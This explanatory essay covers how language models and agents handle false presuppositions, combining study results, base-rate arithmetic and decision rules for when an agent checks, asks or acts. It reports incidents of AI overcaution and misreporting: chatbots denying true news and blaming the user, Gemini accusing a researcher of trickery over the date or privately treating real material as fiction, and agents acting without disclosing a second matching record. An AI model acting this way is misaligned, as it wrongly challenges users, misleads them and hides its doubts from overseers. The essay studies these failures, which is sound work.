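A more careful procedure might catch false assumptions without also challenging true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen tested this in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, using *Cancer-Myth* and three other sets of questions. Two contain real questions, one from a search engine and the other from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The third contains artificial pairs built from a database of facts, with questions such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?"

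The usual procedure has three steps, which this question can illustrate:

1. A model extracts the assumptions, here that Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe.
2. A model checks each assumption, sometimes with the help of retrieved passages, and labels it true or false.
3. A model writes the answer, correcting whatever the check labelled false. If everything passed, it simply answers the question.

The researchers compared several versions of this procedure with plain answering and with simpler prompts, such as first asking the model whether the question contains a false assumption. They also tried GEPA, further training, and switching off parts of a model that earlier work had linked to accepting false premises.

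Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the models tested, scored each answer from 1 to 5. On a question with a false presupposition, 5 meant a clear correction with a good explanation. On a sound question, 5 meant a normal answer with no needless doubt. The researchers combined the two averages, V_F for false presuppositions and V_T for sound questions, into one expected score:

P_F·V_F + (1 − P_F)·V_T

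where P_F is the share of real questions that contain a false presupposition. They estimated it at 0.13 by labelling 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots.

The next table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash on the cancer questions, without retrieved passages. The middle columns give the percentage of answers that scored 5, and the last column gives the result of applying the formula to all the published scores.

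| Method | False presupposition clearly corrected | Sound question answered normally | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answering | 29% | 100% | 4.63 |
| GEPA, tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% | 4.65 |
| Extract, then check | 57% | 63% | 3.80 |
| GEPA, tuned on false presuppositions only | 97% | 21% | 2.86 |
| Ask first whether an assumption is false | 92% | 5% | 1.66 |

For plain answering, the calculation is 0.13 × 2.19 + 0.87 × 5.00. Wang and colleagues conclude that plain answering is the best method by this measure. They also conclude that methods that catch more false presuppositions reject more true ones in almost every setting.

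That conclusion understates how well the prompt tuned on both sound questions and questions with false presuppositions performed. Its expected score equals that of plain answering, and it corrected many more false presuppositions while scoring only four points lower on sound questions. Some loss on sound questions may be unavoidable, but tuning on both kinds greatly reduced it.

Extra training can make a model reject sound questions if it includes no sound examples on the same subject. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on cancer questions that all contained a false presupposition, together with sound questions from a general collection. The model then rejected every sound cancer question in the test. It had probably learned to assume that any question about cancer contains a mistake.

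On the Reddit questions, Gemini clearly corrected 70% of the false presuppositions with or without the step of extracting and checking presuppositions. With that step, the share of questions without false presuppositions that it answered normally fell from 100% to 93%.

### Why the checking step fails

To find which step was failing, the researchers skipped the extraction and gave the checker assumptions they knew were in the questions. On the cancer set, Gemini rejected 93% of the false assumptions but accepted only 33% of the true ones. With web search, the figures were 96% and 31%. Written reasoning made the imbalance worse, with 98% and 22% when Gemini had no passages. A small model specialised in medicine did about as well as Gemini, so a lack of general medical knowledge doesn't seem to explain the problem.

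Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to a checker that rejects whatever it can't prove. Their prompt allows only the words "true" and "false", so the checker has no way to mark a statement as unproven. If it labels every unproven statement "false", it will catch nearly every falsehood but also reject many true statements. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) tested a different system with a third option, "Not Enough Evidence", and Llama 3.1 chose it for nearly half of the claims it judged without outside sources.

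Facts about private lives are especially hard to prove. A patient may take for granted that her aunt has no symptoms, which a web search can't confirm. Gemini did much better on assumptions from the database of public facts, accepting 76% of the true ones with web search. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, found a related pattern when models judged news articles from their text alone. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled genuine entertainment stories fake more often than genuine hard news, by 8.8 and 10.1 percentage points respectively. One recurring error was treating claims about private life as impossible to verify. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap.

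Extracting an assumption from a question can also remove the reason to believe it. In one sound question from the cancer set, an oncologist has advised a pregnant woman with breast cancer to end the pregnancy, and her husband asks about surrogacy agencies. Wang and colleagues recorded the assumption as "terminating the pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment", with a separate note that it came from a doctor. The statement is doubtful as a general rule, but the husband was reporting advice about one patient. The published checking prompt includes the assumption but not the original question.

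Whether a checker wrongly rejects true assumptions or wrongly accepts false ones also seems to depend on what it has to judge. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 16% of the true cancer assumptions, but in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* it rated nearly every question as sound, including those with false premises.

The procedure is also weak outside the checking step. Gemini rejected 93% of the false assumptions it was given directly, but the full procedure clearly corrected only 57%. The extraction step probably missed some of them.

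### Why rare falsehoods make false alarms common

Even a checker that catches nearly every falsehood can be wrong most of the time if falsehoods are rare. Suppose 130 of 1,000 presuppositions are false, in line with the 13% estimate, and the checker performs as Gemini did with web search.

| | Checker rejects | Checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 130 false presuppositions | 125 | 5 |
| 870 true presuppositions | 600 | 270 |

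The checker is right about 39% of the time, whereas accepting every presupposition would be right 87% of the time. Only 17% of the checker's roughly 725 challenges are justified. A checker that catches 96% of the false presuppositions would have to accept at least 86% of the true ones to beat accepting everything.

This example applies the 13% rate for whole questions to single presuppositions. A question with one false presupposition usually contains true ones too, so the share of presuppositions that are false is probably below 13%, and a lower share would make the checker look worse. The example also counts all errors equally, although missing a patient's false belief that nothing can be done may be far more serious than questioning a true statement.

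The 13% rate of false presuppositions is uncertain. With only 100 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%, and the two rounds of labelling disagreed on 15 of the questions. But accepting everything would still be more accurate than using the checker even if the rate were 25%, as in the Reddit collection. Accepting everything would then be right 75% of the time, and the checker 47%. The checker would be more accurate only if more than about 42% of presuppositions were false.

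The base rate may be much lower for instruction files, where Ghimire and Damian estimate that about 2.2% of paths are wrong. At that rate, only 3% of this checker's challenges would be justified. However, an agent can check a path much better by listing the folder than by asking a model whether the path sounds right.

### True statements that models rejected

Models have also rejected true statements without being told to be suspicious. On the morning of January 3, 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Wired asked four chatbots why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured Nicolás Maduro, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. The question presupposes both events. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It also blamed the user's supposed confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation, according to Marcus's *Why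 ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the premise, while Claude and Google's chatbot accepted it.

These answers had the form that scores well on tests of false presuppositions. They identified the premise, denied it and explained how someone might have come to believe it. The premise was also implausible to a model whose information ended before the event. GPT-4o rejected unlikely claims more readily than likely ones, which helped it reject invented magic shows but would also make it more likely to reject surprising news that was true.

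Old training data is only part of the explanation. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, but that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days after the raid by searching the web. The article therefore attributes the failure to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Perplexity's spokesperson gave Wired another reason, saying that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to it.

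Models have also wrongly disputed the current date. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) describes how the researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release, and it would not accept that the year was 2025. It accused Karpathy of trickery. The model had no internet connection and its training data ended in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

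Sometimes a model rejects a true assumption without telling the user. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes how Gemini 3 Pro responded to a request to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events. A summary of the model's reasoning called the material a "purely fictional scenario" set in 2025, but the model carried on editing. It accepted the date in Stalnaker's sense, for the purpose of the task, while treating the date as invented in its reasoning.

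An agent that gets the date wrong can also do its work badly. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes an agent that offered to add references about a war while converting a website. All the links led to missing pages. When the user asked about them, the agent explained why it thought 2026 had not arrived.

These are isolated incidents that people reported because they were striking, so they don't show how often models reject true statements. But they suggest that telling a model it is wrong may not be enough to correct it. In *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a New Yorker told ChatGPT in April 2026 that Zohran Mamdani had been mayor since January, and it repeated that the mayor was Eric Adams. Gemini 3 accepted the year and apologised to Karpathy once it could look up current information.

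## When an agent should accept, check, ask or object

An agent that never questions assumptions may make errors such as cancelling a stranger's flight, but if it questions all of them, it will challenge many users who are right. There are two main proposals for deciding which assumptions to question. Zhao and colleagues set a standard for what an agent must establish before it acts, while decision theorists weigh the benefit of a check against the burden it imposes. The two proposals lead to the same decision in many everyday cases but differ when an error is unlikely but irreversible.

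### The look-or-ask standard

Zhao and colleagues start with a request, u, that asks the agent to take one action. Π(u) is the set of claims the action rests on, whether the user presupposed them or stated them. The agent's evidence, σ, is the set of situations that could have produced everything it has observed. The action is licensed if every claim φ in Π(u) is in at least one of these states before the user loses the chance to object:

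- **Settled:** σ ⊆ φ, which means that the claim is true in every situation the evidence leaves open.
- **Resolved:** the agent raised the claim as an open question, and the user either decided it in favour of the action or authorized the action anyway.
- **Disclosed:** the agent told the user about the claim while someone could still undo the action.

The condition σ ⊆ φ has the same form as Stalnaker's C ⊆ p, with the agent's evidence in place of the common ground. A hearer can meet Stalnaker's condition by accommodation, that is, by deciding to treat p as settled. Accepting a claim doesn't change which situations could have produced a search result, so an agent can't meet σ ⊆ φ this way, and silent accommodation never justifies an action.

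The user's word alone isn't enough support for a claim either. If a user asks an agent to delete a folder and adds "It is empty", that claim is added to Π(u) and still needs support. But if the agent replies that the folder contains one file and the user tells it to go ahead, the agent may delete the folder even though the claim was false.

For the request to cancel "the" reservation for Sophia Silva, the result depends on what the search returns.

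| What the search returns | The claim that one reservation fits | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Every match, and there is only one | Settled | Cancel it |
| One match and a total of two | Refuted | Ask which one the user means |
| Only the first match | Open, even if there is no other | Ask |

If customers can restore a cancelled booking, the agent may also cancel first and then tell the user that another reservation matches or might match. But agents don't reliably tell the user. When Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible for 13 agents, those that had held back acted more often. Twelve agents acted after a search counted two records, and 11 of them told the user about the second record in at most half of those runs.

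The standard has a precedent in American agency law, which covers people who act for others. Zhao and colleagues cite a 1958 restatement of that law, under which an agent who should realize that an instruction could have conflicting interpretations ordinarily "is not authorized to act".

Zhao and colleagues wrote the standard for actions on records, so applying it to pyflow's stale test command requires deciding which action must meet it. Running `pytest tests/ifds` is closer to a lookup, since it normally changes nothing. Handing over the fix as tested must meet the standard, because it relies on the claim that the relevant tests ran. An agent can establish that claim by finding the new folder and running the tests there. If it can't find the tests, it may still hand over the fix as long as it says that no tests ran, because the developer can reject the change.

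Once the right tests have run, the agent's work no longer depends on the stale line, so the standard doesn't require the agent to mention it. Mentioning it would still prevent the same error in later sessions.

### When nothing the agent can read would help

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what careful behaviour can achieve. Suppose there is one reservation for Sophia Silva in situation w and two in situation w′, but the user's request and the operator's standing instructions are the same in both. Suppose also that every read-only call the agent may make returns the same results with the same probabilities in w and w′, whatever the agent has read so far. The two situations are then "observationally equivalent".

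Let α(w) be the probability that, when the agent stops reading, its next move is to act. Then, for any agent,

α(w) = α(w′)

The proof follows a run one move at a time. The agent starts from the same text in both situations, so it chooses its first move with the same probabilities. If that move is a search, the possible results also have the same probabilities, and so does any text the agent might see when it chooses its next move. The same reasoning applies to each later move until the agent stops reading. Before it asks a question, therefore, an agent can't act less often in the situation with two reservations than in the other.

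If the situations look similar but not identical, the result holds approximately. If the probability of any set of possible transcripts differs by at most ε between the two situations, then α(w) and α(w′) also differ by at most ε. For example, if ε is 0.05, an agent that acts 90% of the time when there is one reservation must act at least 85% of the time when there are two.

A further proposition covers added checks, such as a warning in the prompt or a second model that reviews each call. Let α*(w) be the probability of acting with the check in place, and let r(w) = α(w) − α*(w) be the amount by which the check reduces acting. In observationally equivalent situations,

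r(w) = r(w′)

This follows from applying the earlier result to the agent with and without the check, then subtracting. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests involve a second reservation that the search never shows, and a warning makes the agent act 30 percentage points less often. The warning stops the agent in 6 of those 20 cases and in 294 of the other 980.

Zhao and colleagues got results close to this when they added a line to the prompt that limited agents to what the user's words authorize. The line reduced how often most agents acted by more than 20 percentage points, even when only one record matched. When the search returned only the first match, each agent's rate of acting with the line in place differed by no more than 9 points between cases where one record matched and cases where two did.

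These propositions apply only until the agent asks, because the user's answer may distinguish the two situations. They also don't apply when some permitted call would give different results in the two situations. For example, when a path may be stale, listing the project's folders shows whether the tests have moved.

Changing the tool can also help. Zhao and colleagues simulated a shop where two customers had the same name and postcode, and made the lookup tool withhold the account until the agent supplied the right street. Agents then never changed the wrong customer's account, and they completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name and postcode. However, the simulated user always knew the street and gave it truthfully. The most extreme form of the problem, a tool that returns only the first match, may be uncommon. Among 418 lookup tools, the researchers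 found only four that clearly did this, and three of those were in benchmarks.

### Weighing a check against its cost

The look-or-ask standard takes no account of how likely or how harmful an error is. Value-of-information theory, which Ronald Howard set out in 1966, measures information by how much it improves a decision. Eric Horvitz brought similar reasoning to software that shares control with its user in 1999. In the simplest version, p is the chance that an assumption is false, L is the loss from acting on it if it is, and c is the cost of checking. If the check always catches the error in time, it is worthwhile when

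p × L > c

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, developed a version for language model agents. The model lists the things the user might want and gives each possibility θ a probability b(θ). U(θ, a) is the value of action a to a user who wants θ. The best action available now is worth

V(b) = the largest value, over all actions a, of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

The model then considers several questions. For each one, it predicts the possible answers y and estimates the new probabilities b_y that each answer would lead to. The value of a question q is the expected improvement in the decision:

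VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent asks the highest-value question if its value exceeds c, then recalculates. It acts when no question's value exceeds c.

This method takes the stakes into account. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, correctly guessing an animal earned 1 point and correctly diagnosing a disease earned 10. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of each answer, and asking a question would remove all doubt but deduct 0.2 points. Before that deduction, asking would raise the expected score by 0.1 points for the animal and 1 point for the disease, so the agent should ask only about the disease. A fixed confidence threshold would treat both cases the same way because the agent is equally sure of each answer. Across guessing, diagnosis, flight and shopping tasks, the method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

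The stale test command is a reversible case. Ghimire and Damian estimate that about 2.2% of the paths in instruction files are wrong, and the stale command led Claude Sonnet to make about two extra calls. Trusting the path therefore adds an expected 0.022 × 2 = 0.044 calls, while listing the folder first adds one. The agent should run the command and read the output. If no tests ran, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, and it is then worth searching for the folder.

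That calculation assumes that the agent notices the failure and doesn't hand over an untested fix. If missed failures mean that a stale path wastes an average of 100 calls' worth of someone's time, the expected loss rises to 2.2 calls, and listing the folder first is worthwhile.

Cancelling Sophia Silva's reservation is irreversible. Suppose the search shows only the first match, 2% of requests have a second match, and the agent then picks the wrong one half the time, so p is 1%. If replacing a lost flight costs $800, the expected loss is $8. Answering a question might take 50 cents' worth of the user's time, so the agent should ask. Asking is worthwhile unless p is below 0.50 ÷ 800, or 1 in 1,600. If the passenger could restore the booking with $20 worth of effort, the expected loss would be 20 cents and the agent should cancel without asking.

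The agent also has to ask a question whose answer can tell the reservations apart. Asking for a booking number would do this, but asking "Is there only one?" would not if the user doesn't know. In the simulated shop, two of the newest models made 14 changes after raising a doubt about the account. Ten of these changes followed an answer that couldn't tell the accounts apart, and none followed an answer that could.

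Checks make mistakes too. Suppose a check finds a share d of false assumptions and wrongly stops the agent on a share f of true ones, each time at a cost M. It is then worthwhile when

d × p × L − f × (1 − p) × M > c

The checker that used web search on cancer questions challenged 96% of false assumptions (d = 0.96) but also 69% of true ones (f = 0.69). If 13% of assumptions are false, such a check is a net benefit only if missing a false assumption does almost five times as much harm as challenging a true one.

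### Where the two proposals disagree

The look-or-ask standard requires the agent to look or ask however unlikely a second match is. Suppose the search can't rule out a second match, and the chance of cancelling the wrong flight is 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is 8 cents, which is less than the 50 cents of the user's time that asking takes, so by the cost comparison the agent should go ahead. The standard still requires it to ask, which over 10,000 requests uses $5,000 of users' time to prevent, on average, one $800 loss.

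If users tire of questions, there is a stronger case for weighing the burden of checking or asking against the harm of a mistake. Someone who gets the same unnecessary question every day may start approving without reading, even when the question matters. The standard also can't remove every unchecked assumption. For example, a search described as returning every match establishes the number of reservations only if that description is correct. Zhao and colleagues judge each result by what the tool really does, but the agent knows only the description. It therefore has to accept some background facts without checking, and weighing the burden against the harm is a reasonable way to choose them.

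The best defence of the standard is that perhaps nobody knows p. In Dong and colleagues' method, the model estimates the probabilities itself. If the search never returns a second record, the model might know how common duplicates are in general but can't tell whether this request involves one. The same propositions apply to an agent that uses their method as to any other agent.

A worse problem arises if the agent has already accommodated the assumption. In the earlier example of four situations, a newcomer who accepted the old folder ruled out both situations in which the tests had moved. If b gives those situations a probability of zero, ordinary updating can never raise it. The calculated value of looking for the folder is also zero, so an agent that accommodates the assumption before calculating will see no reason to check. This problem didn't arise in the animal and disease tasks because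 the agent chose from a fixed set of candidates that included the right answer.

The calculation can also omit harm to people other than the user. Dong and colleagues define U as how well an action serves the user and c as the user's time and effort. The other Sophia Silva is not the user, so neither term automatically includes the loss of her flight. The $800 in the worked example covers that loss only because someone thought to include it, and even then the user saves time at her risk.

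The standard seems the better guide for permanent actions that affect other people. An error in estimating p can do the most damage there, and such actions are a small part of most agents' work, so the agent shouldn't have to ask too many questions. A coding session contains hundreds of minor assumptions, and many of the false ones would show up in a failed call that does little harm. For those, it works better to weigh the harm of an error against the effort of checking, as long as the agent reads the results of its calls.

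### Descriptions, rules and facts only the operator knows

How an agent should respond to a line in an instruction file depends on the kind of claim it contains. The agent can usually check a description of the code quickly. For example, if the file lists React 18 as the dashboard's framework, the agent can read the installed version in one call. It should do so because writing for the wrong version would affect all its new code. It shouldn't ask the user, who would probably have to look up the answer too.

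Evidence can't settle a rule such as "Use print() for progress messages", but an agent that follows the rule assumes the team still wants it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the team does. The agent can still follow the rule and report that the existing modules use logging, because a few print calls are easy to change during review.

Claude Code mostly did this in Xu and Wu's experiment, so its choices look better by the look-or-ask standard than its high rate of following stale files suggests. Codex CLI's rewrites of existing code look worse, because they put much more working code at risk and its final messages rarely disclosed the conflict. With the sentence that Xu and Wu added, the user has already answered the question of what to do when documentation and code disagree.

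Only the operator can know some facts. A company might tell its agent, "Every caller on this line has already proved their identity." If the agent has no tool to confirm this, it may be unable to tell whether the statement is true, because a dishonest caller would give the same answers as an honest one. But the speaker is in a position to know, which is the same reason Bob had for believing Alice about her sister. That justifies accepting the statement for ordinary work. For irreversible actions, the operator could build the identity check into the lookup, as in the shop experiment, because a sentence in the prompt gives the agent no way to notice when the check has failed.

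### When nobody is there to answer

In Xu and Wu's experiment, the agents worked unattended and the software approved their file edits automatically. An agent in this position can't ask anyone whether a claim is true, so it has to find out another way or disclose the claim. Disclosure helps only if someone reads the message while they can still undo the action. That is possible with a proposed code change, which can wait for review, but not with an email that someone has already read.

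When nobody is available to answer, an agent that asks has to wait. Suppose the user will return in the morning and the delay would cost $20. The expected loss from cancelling Sophia Silva's reservation was $8, so the cost comparison favours cancelling at once, despite a 1% chance of cancelling another passenger's flight. The look-or-ask standard still requires the agent to leave the reservation alone. This conflict is more serious than the one at a 1 in 10,000 risk, because the cost of delay can make the comparison favour acting even when errors are fairly common.

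The agent can often make waiting less of a problem by finishing everything that doesn't depend on the answer and leaving the cancellation ready for approval. This won't help if the refund deadline is midnight and no one answers by then. The operator can plan for that with an instruction such as "If more than one reservation matches, cancel none and list them." This works only if the search reveals that there is more than one match.

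### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's Model Spec contains elements of both proposals. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI wants the model to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI gives the example of a model that wrongly responds to "clean up my desktop" by deleting all the files. The model should also take extra care with tool calls that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

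Under OpenAI's rules, a model that can't carry out an instruction should say so explicitly and then try to follow the rest. An agent that finds the documented test folder missing would therefore normally have to mention it. Most of the agents that Mehtiyev and colleagues tested did not, but those were Claude models, which the rules don't cover. According to the October 2025 version of the rules, a model running in someone else's application can't know whether there is a user separate from the developer, so an agent may not know whether anyone will read its question.

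OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar in practice to the previous one.

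The principle that the model should control and communicate side effects used to be a root rule, which nobody could override, but a user can now override it explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets this change, but it fits the look-or-ask standard, under which a user can authorize an action despite an open doubt.

The new version also has a root rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task shows signs of being a simulation or test. This rule makes sense because unnecessary care in a simulation wastes a little effort, while carelessness in a real system can do permanent damage.

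Mowshowitz quotes another passage that limits how far the model may act on its predictions of what a user wants. The model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction "as a decision the user has already made". The passage is about second thoughts rather than false assumptions, but the same reasoning would count against cancelling a reservation only because the agent is 90% sure the user means that one.

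Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic calls the document its "final authority" on this for its general-access models, but acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to it. The constitution covers how Claude should help Anthropic, the operators who build products on Anthropic's models, and the users of those products.

Anthropic may also give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific matters, including tool use. In its summary of the constitution, Anthropic says these guidelines can draw on details Claude would not otherwise know, and that it wants Claude to put them ahead of more general forms of helpfulness. This is the argument from Alice's sister again, and it also gives Claude good reason to accept an operator's statement about the operator's own business. Claude has less reason to rely on a line about where a project keeps its tests,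 because Claude can look for the folder itself.
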